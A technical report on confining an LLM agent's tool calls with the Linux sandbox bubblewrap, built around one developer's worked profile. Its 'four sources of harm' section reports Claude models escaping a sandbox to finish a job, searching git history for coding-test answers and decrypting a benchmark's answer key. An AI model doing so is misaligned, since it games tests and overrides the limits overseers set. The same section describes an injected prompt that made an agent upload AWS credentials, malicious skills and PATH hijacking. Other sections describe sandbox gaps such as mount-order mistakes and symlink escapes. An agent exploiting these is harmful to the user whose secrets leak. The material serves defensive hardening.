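# Bubblewrap sandboxes for the tools of an LLM agent, with forbidden paths hidden from view

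## Why an agent's tools are sandboxed, and the Linux terms needed

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts another program inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces on that program and everything it starts. Inside, the program can reach only the files made available to it. Bubblewrap was first used for desktop applications. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses it to sandbox shell commands.

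In this report, an *agent* is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A *tool* is a function or program that runs at the model's request, such as a shell command, a file editor or a package manager. The *harness* is the software around the model that receives the tool calls, runs them and returns the results. The model only produces text, so an agent can act on a computer only through the harness and the tools.

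One example will serve throughout. A developer, Ana, has set an agent to work in the directory `/home/ana/shop`, which holds the code of a web shop. Her home directory looks like this:

```
/home/ana/
    .aws/        credentials for Amazon's cloud services
    .ssh/        keys for logging in to other machines
    shop/
        .env     a file with the database password
        .git/    the recorded history of the project
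        src/     the source code
```

The agent needs the source code and has some use for the history. It has no reason to read the keys or the cloud credentials. The password is harder to deal with because it is inside the directory the agent has to work in.

### One tool call, from text to process

Suppose Ana asks the agent to check that the shop still builds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical harness handles such a request. The harness assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, stored notes from earlier sessions, and the request itself. It sends the list to the model, which returns structured text, here the name of the shell tool with the argument `npm run build`. npm is the usual package manager for JavaScript, and it also runs a project's own scripts. The harness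 parses the text, runs the tool, appends the output to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

A tool call is only text until the harness runs the tool. To run it, the harness requests a new process, or running program, from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The new process starts as a copy of the harness, which the shell then replaces. It keeps the harness's user identity, group memberships, working directory and normally its environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. The shell starts npm in the same way, npm starts further programs, and each of them inherits the same identity.

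When any of these processes opens a file, the kernel compares the identity of the process with the file's owner and permissions. Only Ana's account can read her private keys, but the process runs under that account, so it can read them too. The kernel has no record of whether a person typed the command or a model generated it. File permissions protect Ana's files from other users of the machine, but not from programs that run under her account.

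A harness can add its own checks, but they need somewhere safe to run. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose assistant that runs on the user's own machine. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. The researchers count this as a breach of privilege separation, the practice of running security checks separately from the code they restrict. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, does start the whole agent inside a sandbox and restricts it to specific paths. The researchers excluded coding agents because, they argue, vendors control those environments more tightly, so the findings do not directly apply to coding agents. But the inheritance of rights is a property of Linux, so it affects every harness that starts a shell without further measures, including those of coding agents.

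### Four sources of harm

The simplest source of harm is a mistake. A model might mistake a directory for old build output and delete it, and with Ana's rights it can delete any file she could. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering report *How we contain Claude across products*, weaker models are more likely to misread a situation in this way.

*Prompt injection* is text that the agent reads and the model wrongly follows as an instruction. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the instruction comes through the user, from indirect injection, where it is hidden in a web page, a PDF, an email or the response of an online service. Both work because the model receives instructions and data in one list of messages, with nothing that reliably separates them. Training helps a good deal. Anthropic reports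 that on one benchmark, such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases after a hundred adaptive attempts.

The same report describes a test with a very different result. In February 2026 an internal tester persuaded an employee, by email, to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so they don't give a general failure rate. The model's defences relied on the user's prompt as evidence of what the user wanted, but here someone else had written it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely a file boundary that keeps `.aws` out of reach and a network boundary that blocks the upload.

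Malicious code in a dependency can do harm even if the model makes no mistake. A project like Ana's can depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers, and a package manager may run a package's scripts while installing it. Developers took this risk long before agents existed, but agents increase it because they install software without a person watching and because they use a new kind of dependency, the *skill*. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with programs, that extends what an agent can do. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

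Finally, a capable model may exceed its permissions to complete a task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job, search a project's git history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were running on and decrypt its answer key, all without an attacker's involvement. Better models may not solve the problem, because Anthropic thinks they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

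Anthropic counts misuse by the user as a further risk. Bubblewrap protects Ana from programs that act in her name, but it doesn't prevent misuse by Ana herself, since she can always start a program outside the sandbox. According to the project's security policy, unless bubblewrap is installed with administrator rights, it forms no barrier between the user and the operating system, because a malicious user could write an equivalent tool.

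The cause of the harm hardly matters for that purpose. A mistaken command, an injected command, a poisoned package and a model that does more than it was asked all result in a process running as Ana, and none of them can leak credentials from the sandbox if the credentials never enter it.

### Why checking the command does not settle what it will do

The harness can't reliably identify dangerous commands by reading them before they run. For `npm run build`, npm looks up the "build" entry in the shop directory's `package.json` and passes that line to a shell. The line typically starts a bundler, a program that merges source files into something a browser can load. The bundler reads a configuration file, which is often itself a program, and loads plugins from the project's dependencies. Any of this code can open `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` as easily as it opens the source code. The command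 looks the same even if a plugin has become malicious, or if the agent edited `package.json` earlier, as it may have done.

The first word of the command also doesn't guarantee which program will run. The shell finds `npm` by searching the directories listed in an environment variable. Pirch and colleagues warn that a skill that can change this variable, or overwrite a helper script, can make a trusted command name run a different program.

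A more thorough checker could also read `package.json`, the configuration and all the plugins, but it would then have to predict a program's behaviour from its text. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. A cautious checker could refuse whatever it cannot analyse, but it would then refuse most real builds. Even a correct verdict can become wrong if a file changes between the check and the run.

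A person asked to approve the command sees the same three words and is probably busy. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of such requests. A second model can judge the command instead. Anthropic's classifier for this purpose stops about 83% of overeager actions before they run, so about one in six still get through.

The alternative is to limit the process without deciding what the command means. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the manual page for the sandbox in Claude Code, says that permission rules check a command's text before it runs. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process and its children, and the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Rules about the text are still of some use, for instance against a command that would plainly wipe out the directory the agent is allowed to change.

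### Least privilege

The usual rule for how much a process should be able to reach is *least privilege*: every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that it also narrows the search when somebody suspects misuse, since fewer programs could have been responsible.

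Another of the eight principles, *fail-safe defaults*, applies to how the limits are written. A system starts with no access and lists what it permits. If someone forgets an entry in that list, a program fails and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten entry in a list of prohibitions leaves access open without causing a failure that would reveal the mistake.

For Ana's build, least privilege roughly means being able to read the source code, read and execute the installed programs and libraries, and write the build output. The build does not need `.ssh` or `.aws`. It probably does not need `.env` either, although a test that starts the shop and connects to the database would. Ordinary Linux permissions cannot easily express these limits because they apply to users, and the build runs as Ana's user.

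Some writers on agents also apply the principle to the choice of tools. Del Rosario and colleagues would give an agent only the calculator while it calculates, and the email tool only when it needs to send an email. This limits which tools the model can call, while a sandbox limits what a tool can access once it runs, so the two can be used together. The difference is clear with a shell, because that one tool can start any program on the machine.

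### The Linux terms

Linux arranges all files in a single tree that starts at `/`, the root. To add a disk or other file system to the tree, the kernel *mounts* it at a directory, and paths through that directory then lead into it. A *mount namespace* gives a group of processes a private view of the tree. According to *mount_namespaces(7)* in the Linux man-pages, mount namespaces isolate the list of mounts, so processes in different namespaces see distinct directory hierarchies. If Ana starts a build from her terminal in a separate mount namespace, the path `/home/ana/.ssh` can exist for the terminal but not for the build.

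Bubblewrap builds a sandbox's file tree mostly from two kinds of mount. A *tmpfs* is a file system in memory that starts empty and disappears when the sandbox ends. A *bind mount* makes an existing file or directory appear at a chosen place in a file tree without copying it, so a write through the mount changes the original unless the mount is read-only. Bubblewrap starts with an empty tmpfs as the new root and adds bind mounts to it. The order of the mounts matters, and the next section follows that order.

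Mounting normally requires administrator rights. A *user namespace* is a kernel feature that gives an ordinary user administrator-like rights only inside a sandbox. These rights let the user arrange mounts there but give no power over other people's files outside.

Programs use *system calls* to get services from the kernel, such as opening a file or a network connection. A *seccomp filter* is a list of rules the kernel uses to block certain system calls from a process. It can block a whole kind of operation, but it cannot read the path name passed to a system call, so it cannot block access to `.env` alone. *Landlock* is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process limit its own file access with path-based rules, without changing the file tree it sees.

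The *profile* is the full list of mounts and restrictions that a sandbox starts with. A *forbidden path* is a file or directory that the profile's author has decided the tool must not reach. The profile can handle it in three ways. The path is *absent* if the profile never mounts it, as with `.ssh` when only the shop directory goes into the sandbox. It is *masked* if an empty stand-in covers it, which suits `.env` because the directory containing it has to be in the sandbox. It is *denied* if it remains visible but any attempt to open it fails with an error.

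### Where bubblewrap comes from

Bubblewrap split off in 2016 from Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications on Linux. Its code comes from a helper program in xdg-app (Flatpak's original name) and, more distantly, from linux-user-chroot. According to bubblewrap's README, container tools such as Docker are meant for administrators, and any user with access to them can trivially gain full control of the machine. Flatpak needed a tool that was safe for any user to run.

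User namespaces were meant to provide this, but in 2016 they had a poor reputation after at least one flaw let local users take over the system, and several distributions disabled them for ordinary users. Bubblewrap therefore ran *setuid*, that is, with administrator rights no matter who started it, and offered only a subset of what user namespaces allow. Because it ran with those rights, its developers wanted it small enough for others to audit, unlike its rival Firejail, which combines the privileged part with many desktop features. Version 0.11.0 has about 4,500 lines of C, by Debian's count. Where the kernel lets ordinary users create user namespaces, bubblewrap needs no special rights.

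Because bubblewrap is small, it leaves the choice of protections to its caller. The project's security policy describes it as "a toolkit for constructing sandbox environments", not a finished sandbox with a policy of its own. Some users want a security boundary and others only want to rearrange the file system for a program, and the protection depends entirely on the arguments that the caller passes to the command, `bwrap`. The caller is therefore responsible for gaps in that protection. For example, when an application under Flatpak was found to be able to send input to the terminal that had started it, the bubblewrap project classed this as a vulnerability in Flatpak, which had assumed that sharing a terminal was harmless. To prevent this, the caller must add either the option that starts the program in a new terminal session or a seccomp filter.

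An agent's harness calls Bubblewrap, so the harness's defaults largely determine what the sandbox protects. According to Anthropic's manual page, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read nearly the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` (`~` stands for the home directory), until the user excludes those paths. On Ana's machine, `npm run build` could therefore read her private keys even with Bubblewrap working as designed. Anthropic's announcement said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys, but under these settings only the network boundary prevents the theft.

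## How bubblewrap builds a sandbox, step by step

A harness starts bubblewrap like any other program, by running `bwrap` with the options that make up the profile, followed by the tool's own command, in Ana's case `npm run build`. Bubblewrap builds the sandbox around its own process and then replaces itself with that command, so none of the project's code runs before the restrictions are in place. Bubblewrap needs extra rights to build the file tree and has to give them up before the command starts, which explains most of the order in which it works.

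### From bwrap to the command

The most important of these rights is the right to mount, which Ana does not have. Linux reserves it for administrators because some programs run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. For example, `su` checks a password against files in `/etc` before it switches to another account. If Ana could mount her own files over those, `su` would check the password she typed against a list she had written.

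Bubblewrap therefore begins by creating a user namespace, which gives its process the right to mount filesystems, and a mount namespace. In bubblewrap's source code, the map between user IDs inside and outside the user namespace normally has a single entry. If Ana's user ID is 1000, the simplest form of the entry is `1000 1000 1`, which maps ID 1000 inside to ID 1000 outside. The final 1 means that the entry covers only one ID. Because no other account is mapped, files that belong to root appear to belong to "nobody", and the process's rights in the namespace do not extend to them.

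The other namespaces are optional. `--unshare-pid` gives the sandbox its own process list, which hides processes running outside it. Other options isolate the network, hostname and shared memory, and `--unshare-all` creates every kind of namespace at once. A profile without these options restricts file access but leaves the network and process list unchanged.

Next, bubblewrap mounts an empty tmpfs as the new root, which contains no files until the profile adds them. A bind mount has its source in the old tree and its destination in the new one, so bubblewrap needs both trees during setup. Simon McVittie, who maintains Debian's bubblewrap package, explains in the security notice *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* (2026) that the host's tree is at `/oldroot` and the sandbox's tree is at `/newroot` during this stage.

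Bubblewrap then carries out the profile's file operations in command-line order, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page. It creates missing parent directories as it goes. The order matters because a later mount covers whatever an earlier one put at the same place or below it. If a profile first covers `/home/ana/.ssh` with an empty tmpfs and then binds all of `/home/ana`, the second mount covers the first and the keys are visible again. With the two options swapped, the keys stay hidden. Bubblewrap accepts both versions without a warning and the build succeeds under both, so only a test that tries to read the keys would reveal the mistake.

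Bubblewrap opens all these paths with Ana's identity, so a profile cannot put a file into the sandbox that she could not open herself. By default it also mounts the host's directories so that device files in them do not work, which prevents a tool from reaching a disk or a camera through one.

When the new tree is complete, bubblewrap unmounts the old one and makes `/newroot` the root. It switches roots with the system call `pivot_root`, which, according to *pivot_root(2)* in the Linux man-pages, moves the old root mount to a place where the caller can unmount it. Unmounting the old root protects Ana's files, because afterwards no path in the sandbox leads to anything the profile left out. An older call, `chroot`, only changes the directory where path lookups begin, so the rest of the tree stays mounted and a process with enough rights can get back into it.

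Files that are already open stay open when `bwrap` switches to the new directory tree. If the harness passes an open host directory on to `bwrap`, the tool can still reach the old tree through that directory. The harness can prevent this by marking its open files so that the kernel closes them when another program starts.

Bubblewrap now drops its *capabilities*, the separate units into which Linux divides an administrator's power. Mounting and unmounting require the one called `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so without it the process cannot add a mount or remove one that hides something. According to Arch Linux's manual page, the sandboxed process keeps no capabilities by default. In the 2024 source code, however, if root starts `bwrap`, the command inherits root's capabilities unless the caller removes them. A harness inside a container may well run as root, in which case its profile should include `--cap-drop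 ALL`.

Bubblewrap sets the kernel's *no-new-privileges* flag before the command starts, so that the command can't regain dropped capabilities by running a setuid program such as `su` or `sudo`. All child processes inherit the flag and none can clear it. With the flag set, a setuid program runs with only the rights of whoever started it. According to bubblewrap's README, setuid programs are the traditional way out of a chroot. Because of the flag, an agent's `sudo apt install` fails in the sandbox even if Ana can use `sudo` without a password.

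Bubblewrap applies a seccomp filter last, if the profile supplies one. It has no filter of its own, so the caller compiles the rules and passes them in through an open file. Until January 2017, bubblewrap loaded the filter earlier, so filters had to allow the system calls that bubblewrap still needed to make, according to the package changelog from Debian (2026). Now a filter can forbid mounting, because bubblewrap finishes mounting before the filter takes effect.

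After that, the process replaces itself with `npm`. Every program that the build starts inherits the same tree and the same limits.

### The README's example, option by option

bubblewrap's README contains a short command that starts a shell in a sandbox. The left column of the table, read downwards after the word `bwrap`, gives the whole command.

| Part of the command | What it does | Why the shell needs it |
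|---|---|---|
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr` | Makes the host's `/usr` appear at the same path, read-only | Nearly all installed programs and libraries are there, including `bash` |
| `--symlink usr/lib64 /lib64` | Creates a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, from `/lib64` to `/usr/lib64` | Programs on common 64-bit PCs expect the loader that starts them under `/lib64` |
| `--proc /proc` | Mounts a fresh `/proc`, where the kernel publishes information about processes | Tools such as `ps` read it |
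| `--dev /dev` | Creates a small new `/dev` with basic devices such as `/dev/null` | Many scripts write to `/dev/null` |
| `--unshare-pid` | Creates a new PID namespace | The shell would run without it, but could see the processes outside |
| `--new-session` | Starts a new terminal session | The shell would run without it, but could send input to Ana's terminal |
| `bash` | Names the command to run | It is the program that the sandbox exists for |

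The README describes the example as incomplete. The shell has no `/home`, so the keys, the cloud credentials and the shop are all absent. It also lacks `/etc` and `/tmp`, which many programs expect. The shell still shares the host's network and keeps all the environment variables it inherited, because no option in the command removes them. The profile would need at least the shop directory for Ana's build to run. Profiles soon grow long, so bubblewrap can also read its options from an open file with `--args`.

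The `--proc` option can fail if the harness already runs in a container. According to Anthropic's manual page, bubblewrap cannot mount a fresh `/proc` in an unprivileged container. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting binds the container's existing `/proc` instead. Sandboxed commands can then see process information that a fresh mount would have hidden. Anthropic recommends the setting only where the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

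### Process 1 and the end of a sandbox

With `--unshare-pid`, bubblewrap leaves a small process of its own inside the sandbox as PID 1, and the command gets PID 2. The `bwrap` process that the harness started stays outside as a monitor.

Process 1 exists to clean up after orphaned processes. When a program ends before its children do, the kernel makes process 1 of the namespace their new parent, and a parent has to collect the exit status of each child that dies. Otherwise the dead children remain in the process table as *zombies*. A build tool like npm doesn't normally do this for processes it didn't start.

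Process 1 also passes the command's exit status to the monitor, which exits with the same status. If a signal killed the command, the status is 128 plus the signal's number, as in an ordinary shell. The harness therefore gets the same result as it would without a sandbox, and reports a failed build to the model as a failure.

But the sandbox can keep running after the command exits. In bubblewrap's source code, the monitor exits as soon as the command does, but process 1 stops only when no other process is left in the sandbox. If the build starts a development server in the background, the harness receives the build's result while the server keeps running, still with write access to the shop.

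`--die-with-parent` closes this gap by having the kernel kill the sandbox's processes when `bwrap` or the program that started it dies. When the monitor exits after the build, process 1 dies too, and the kernel then kills everything else in that PID namespace. The same happens if the harness crashes halfway through a build. Both cases depend on `--unshare-pid`, because without a separate PID namespace a background process can survive the death of the command that started it. With `--die-with-parent`, an agent cannot start a server in one tool call and test it in the next unless the harness keeps a single sandbox open for both.

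### Who may create a user namespace

Bubblewrap has to create a user namespace, but the tool inside seldom needs to create another. By default the tool can do so, and it would then regain the administrator-like rights that bubblewrap has just given up. With those rights, it could rearrange the file tree for its own child processes and call parts of the kernel that are normally closed to it. It could not reach the host's tree this way, since that tree is gone, and the kernel would not let it remove the mounts it inherited.

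`--disable-userns` prevents this with a counter. As Arch Linux's manual page explains, bubblewrap sets the permitted number of user namespaces to 1 and then enters a nested one, which uses up the allowance. A process in the nested namespace cannot raise the limit of the outer one. Debian adopted the option in February 2023, partly so that it would have another means of fixing flaws like CVE-2021-41133, an earlier vulnerability in Flatpak. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded security flaw.)

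Some programs, including Chromium, need user namespaces for their own sandboxes, so a test that opens Ana's shop in Chromium might fail under `--disable-userns`. A profile for ordinary builds can include the option, and the browser tests can use a separate profile without it.

On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, bubblewrap may be unable to create its namespace. Anthropic's manual page attributes this to the default policy of AppArmor, a kernel feature that applies rules to restrict individual programs. Systems usually impose such restrictions because user namespaces give ordinary users access to kernel code that only administrators could previously reach. Some of that code has had serious flaws, including the one that gave user namespaces a poor reputation in 2016.

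Debian (2026), in its package notes, describes a general ban on user namespaces for ordinary users as a trade-off between security risks. The ban makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but it also stops bubblewrap and web browsers from building their sandboxes. Ubuntu's policy is less drastic because AppArmor can exempt individual programs.

The names of the settings are easy to confuse. Debian's general switch is `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`. On modern Debian and Ubuntu kernels it is set to 1, which permits user namespaces. Ubuntu's additional restriction is `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns`, which is active when set to 1. With that restriction active, an administrator who checks only the Debian setting will find user namespaces permitted and still see `bwrap` fail.

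Anthropic and OpenAI recommend different remedies. In its manual page, Anthropic recommends that the administrator add an AppArmor profile that permits `/usr/bin/bwrap` to create user namespaces. According to Anthropic, the profile applies only to `bwrap`, not to the commands it runs in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a manual page for the company's coding agent Codex, instead gives a command that sets Ubuntu's restriction to 0, which lifts the restriction for every program on the machine.

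Anthropic's remedy better follows the principle of least privilege because only one program needs the exemption. However, any program that runs as Ana outside a sandbox can start `bwrap` with any arguments, and the AppArmor profile exempts `bwrap` regardless of what started it. An attacker still gains less from this than from a machine with no restriction.

OpenAI's command works wherever the program is installed. An AppArmor profile for `/usr/bin/bwrap` is narrower and might not apply, because Codex uses the first `bwrap` it finds on the search path and, if there is none, a helper that comes with Codex. The profile would not cover that helper, but OpenAI advises users to install the distribution's package, which makes the profile a workable fix. OpenAI's command makes a broader change, and as written it lasts only until the next restart. The warning then returns, and Ana may be tempted to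 make the change permanent.

### The end of setuid mode

Bubblewrap started with a setuid mode, for kernels that refused user namespaces to ordinary users, and offered it until this year. Debian shipped bubblewrap setuid until January 2021, and Ubuntu stopped doing so in 2018. Under bubblewrap's security policy, this mode should not let a malicious user who runs bubblewrap do anything that a kernel with freely available user namespaces would have prevented.

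That barrier failed in April 2026. *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163* (McVittie, 2026) describes a flaw that let a local user misuse root's rights during setup. To minimize the code running as root, bubblewrap had split the work between an unprivileged process, which prepared the sandbox, and a privileged one, which received requests from the first for individual mounts. The privileged process treated every request as coming from bubblewrap's own code. But the user could attach a debugger to the unprivileged process and use it to control the requests, including requests for overlay mounts, which combine several directories into one and which setuid mode was supposed to forbid.

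The flaw affected versions 0.11.0 and 0.11.1, but only where they were installed setuid. Most distributions did not install them that way. The exceptions were an optional Arch Linux package, Gentoo builds with a particular option, and machines whose administrator had changed the setting by hand. A command that the harness ran outside the sandbox could have exploited the flaw, but a tool already inside a bubblewrap sandbox should not have been able to, because the no-new-privileges flag stops setuid programs from gaining extra rights.

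Version 0.11.2 contained two fixes, which Debian's package keeps as separate patches. The first stops debuggers from attaching to the unprivileged process while it can send requests. The second makes the privileged process refuse every request for an overlay mount in setuid mode. The second fix is more robust because it doesn't depend on the unprivileged process sending only legitimate requests.

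According to bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2*, that version refuses by default to run setuid, and bubblewrap's *Release 0.12.0*, from August 2026, removes setuid mode altogether. The release notes say the mode was removed because other changes in the new version had made it hard to maintain, and because nearly all modern distributions now support user namespaces to some extent. Past vulnerabilities also support the decision, since McVittie lists two, from 2016 and 2020, that likewise mattered only in setuid mode. But without that mode, an ordinary user cannot run an up-to-date bubblewrap on a machine whose policy denies `bwrap` a user namespace. On Ubuntu, whether an agent's tools can have this sandbox at all therefore now depends on the AppArmor rule.

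### Links that led out of the sandbox

Version 0.12.0 also fixed a flaw that was present in every earlier version and did not depend on setuid mode. While the host's tree is still attached at `/oldroot`, bubblewrap sometimes has to create a file or directory inside something it has already mounted, such as a mount point inside an application's own directory. Earlier versions relied on a path beginning in `/newroot` staying there, but a symbolic link in a parent directory could redirect the path to `/oldroot`, causing bubblewrap to create the file on the host.

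McVittie says the flaw affects Flatpak if somebody installs a malicious application, and may affect other application frameworks that work in a similar way. The flaw takes effect before the sandboxed program starts, so a running program cannot use it to break out. The misplaced files belong to the user who launched bubblewrap, who is usually not root.

This is less reassuring for an agent than for an application framework, because the agent's sandbox is meant to protect Ana's own files, and a new file in the wrong part of her home directory can do damage without root privileges. The shop directory is also untrusted, because the tools write to it. If the harness builds a fresh sandbox for each command, a link left by one command is still in the directory when bubblewrap prepares the next sandbox. A harness would have been exposed if its profile made bubblewrap create anything inside the shop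 directory, such as an empty stand-in for a forbidden file that did not exist yet.

The fix is to have the kernel resolve the links safely. Bubblewrap now opens such paths with the system call `openat2` and an option that treats the sandbox's tree as the root for the entire lookup. A link to `/oldroot` then either resolves to a path inside that tree or fails. Kernels older than 5.6 lack the call, so bubblewrap includes a substitute that emulates it. Debian left the substitute out of its package to ensure that the safer mechanism is always used, so the package supports only kernels from 5.10 on.

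Users got the fix at different times. Debian prepared a security update for its stable release on 26 August 2026, a day before the public announcement. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026) rates the severity as high and records the first corrected packages for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 on 19 October, more than seven weeks after the announcement.

### When a failed step should stop the launch

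Normally, if bubblewrap cannot complete a setup step, it exits with an error and never starts the command. Version 0.12.0 added the option `--not-a-security-boundary`, which makes bubblewrap print a warning and continue after certain failures. Arch Linux's manual page gives the example of a nested mount whose settings bubblewrap cannot change because the service that mounts it on demand does not respond in time. Even with this option, bubblewrap does not start the command if it fails to create namespaces, switch the root or drop capabilities.

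The option suits programs that use bubblewrap only to rearrange files. For example, the games platform Steam uses it to run some games with a fixed set of libraries, and there is no benefit in a game failing to start because a network disk is unresponsive.

An agent's profile should leave the option out. Suppose Ana gives the build read-only access to a directory of product photos, and part of that directory is on a network disk. Bubblewrap has to make that nested mount read-only separately. If this step fails and the option lets bubblewrap continue, the photos on the network disk may remain writable, and the only sign is a line in the build output. Without the option, the build fails and Ana can find out why. According to the manual page, future versions may extend the option to other failures, so a profile that is harmless with it today could become weaker after an update.

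## Deciding what a tool can read, write and execute

A profile can start from either of two directory trees. An *empty-root profile* starts from bubblewrap's empty tmpfs and mounts only what the tool needs. A *whole-machine profile* mounts the host's entire tree read-only with `--ro-bind / /`, then makes some directories writable and others unreadable.

When commands may read everything, the helper program that starts Codex's sandboxes uses `--ro-bind / /` to mount the whole filesystem read-only, according to a February 2026 revision of OpenAI's notes on the program, *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026). If the user restricts reading, the helper starts from an empty tmpfs and adds read-only mounts for system directories such as `/usr` and `/etc` and for the directories the user has listed. Before that revision, the bubblewrap version of the sandbox rejected restricted reading as unsupported.

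### A forgotten secret and a broken tool

Suppose Ana writes a whole-machine profile that hides `.ssh` and `.aws`. She later installs a hosting company's command-line program, which stores a login token under `/home/ana/.config`. Her profile doesn't mention that directory, so the next build can read the token. The build still succeeds, so Ana has no reason to check the profile. An empty-root profile follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so the token would be absent unless someone had mounted `.config`.

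The empty root gives no such protection inside a directory that the profile mounts. If Ana adds a file `.env.production` to the shop, both kinds of profile expose it. Patrick McCanna's complete, handwritten empty-root profile in *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access* covers three such files in his project, and he points out that the author has to know the exact path of each. The advantage also disappears if an author tires of failing commands and mounts all of `/home/ana`.

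Those failures happen because the sandbox starts with an empty root. A working agent needs more than its programs and libraries. McCanna's profile also mounts `/etc/resolv.conf` and `/etc/hosts` for looking up network names, `/etc/ssl` for checking certificates, `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group` for user names, his git configuration, and the directory in his home where he keeps Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. If a profile leaves one of these out, its author finds out when a command fails, and the error message can be misleading. For example, if a program is present but its loader is missing, the kernel reports "No such file or directory".

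A whole-machine profile causes few failures of this kind, since every program finds its files in the usual places. Writes still fail outside the directories the profile opens for writing. Anthropic says `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` may need to write outside the project, and recommends opening the specific path each needs instead of running the command outside the sandbox. Opening more paths does not help every tool. Docker and the file watcher `watchman`, which both rely on a background service, do not work in Claude Code's sandbox.

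Each exception to the read-only tree needs an existing file or directory to mount over, because bubblewrap cannot create one in a tree it has already made read-only. A whole-machine profile that hides `/home/ana/.aws` therefore fails to start on a machine where nobody has set up Amazon's tools, unless the harness first checks whether the directory exists. In an empty root, bubblewrap creates missing directories itself.

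A workable compromise, shown in an example in Anthropic's manual page, is to deny reading of the whole home directory and then allow it again for the project. System programs and their settings stay readable, and a new token in `.config` stays hidden without anyone having to list it. Most of Ana's secrets are in her home directory, and the secret files in `/etc` normally belong to root, so she could not read them anyway. She would still have to allow access again to any tools installed in her home directory, such as McCanna's copy of Node.

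### A complete profile for the shop

The following command runs Ana's build from an empty root, assuming she installed Node and npm from her distribution's packages, which put them under `/usr`.

```
bwrap \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr \
    --symlink usr/bin /bin \
    --symlink usr/lib /lib \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --ro-bind /etc/passwd /etc/passwd \
    --ro-bind /etc/group /etc/group \
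    --proc /proc \
    --dev /dev \
    --tmpfs /tmp \
    --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
    --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
    --ro-bind /dev/null /home/ana/shop/.env \
    --unshare-all \
    --unshare-user \
    --disable-userns \
    --new-session \
    --die-with-parent \
    --clearenv \
    --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
    --setenv HOME /home/ana \
    --chdir /home/ana/shop \
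    npm run build
```

The `/usr` line lets the build run any program installed there but not change it. The three symbolic links recreate old paths that are still needed, because npm passes each script line to `/bin/sh` and programs look for their loader and libraries under `/lib` and `/lib64`. On current distributions, these paths are also links into `/usr` on the host.

`/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group` translate user and group numbers into names. Some Node programs stop with an error if they cannot look up the current user. On a modern system, `/etc/passwd` contains no passwords. `--proc` and `--dev` do the same as in the README's example. `--tmpfs /tmp` gives the build its own temporary directory, so it cannot see the temporary files of Ana's other programs.

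Next, `--bind` makes the shop project writable. This is the only writable mount in the profile that is on Ana's disk. The line after it mounts `.git` again as read-only, so the build can read the current version number but cannot alter the history. The `/dev/null` line masks the file that contains the database password, as the next section explains.

`--unshare-all` cuts the build off from the network, among other things. A build doesn't need the network if its dependencies are already installed, but `npm install` does. According to Arch Linux's manual page, `--unshare-all` creates a user namespace only if it can and otherwise continues without it. The profile therefore adds `--unshare-user` to require one, and `--disable-userns` needs that flag too. `--new-session` keeps the build from sending input to Ana's terminal, and `--die-with-parent` ends any server the build leaves running.

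`--clearenv` removes the environment variables inherited from the harness. The two `--setenv` lines then set the variables npm needs, which specify where to find programs and which directory to treat as home. These lines must come after `--clearenv`, or it would delete the variables they set. `--chdir` starts the command in the shop directory.

The profile doesn't mount `/home/ana`, but the directory exists inside the sandbox because bubblewrap created it in the root tmpfs as a parent of the shop directory. npm can write its logs and cache there, and they disappear when the sandbox ends. To make these writes fail with an error instead, a user can add `--remount-ro /` after the last mount. The shop stays writable because, according to the manual page, the option changes only the mount point it names. The option has to come last because bubblewrap cannot create mount points in a read-only root.

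The profile still lets the build change the source code. To prevent that, Ana could mount the shop with `--ro-bind` and then mount only its output directory, say `/home/ana/shop/dist`, with `--bind`. This is closer to least privilege, but a build that begins by deleting `dist` will stop with the message "Device or resource busy", because the kernel will not remove a directory that is a mount point. A build that empties the directory instead will work.

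### The same lines in another order

Suppose Ana tidies the profile and moves the line for `.git` above the line for the shop:

```
    --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
    --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
```

When bubblewrap reaches the `.git` line, the new tree has no shop directory yet. Bubblewrap creates `/home/ana/shop/.git` in the tmpfs and mounts the history there, read-only. It then mounts the whole shop on `/home/ana/shop`, which covers the read-only mount. The path `/home/ana/shop/.git` now leads into the writable shop, so the build can change the history.

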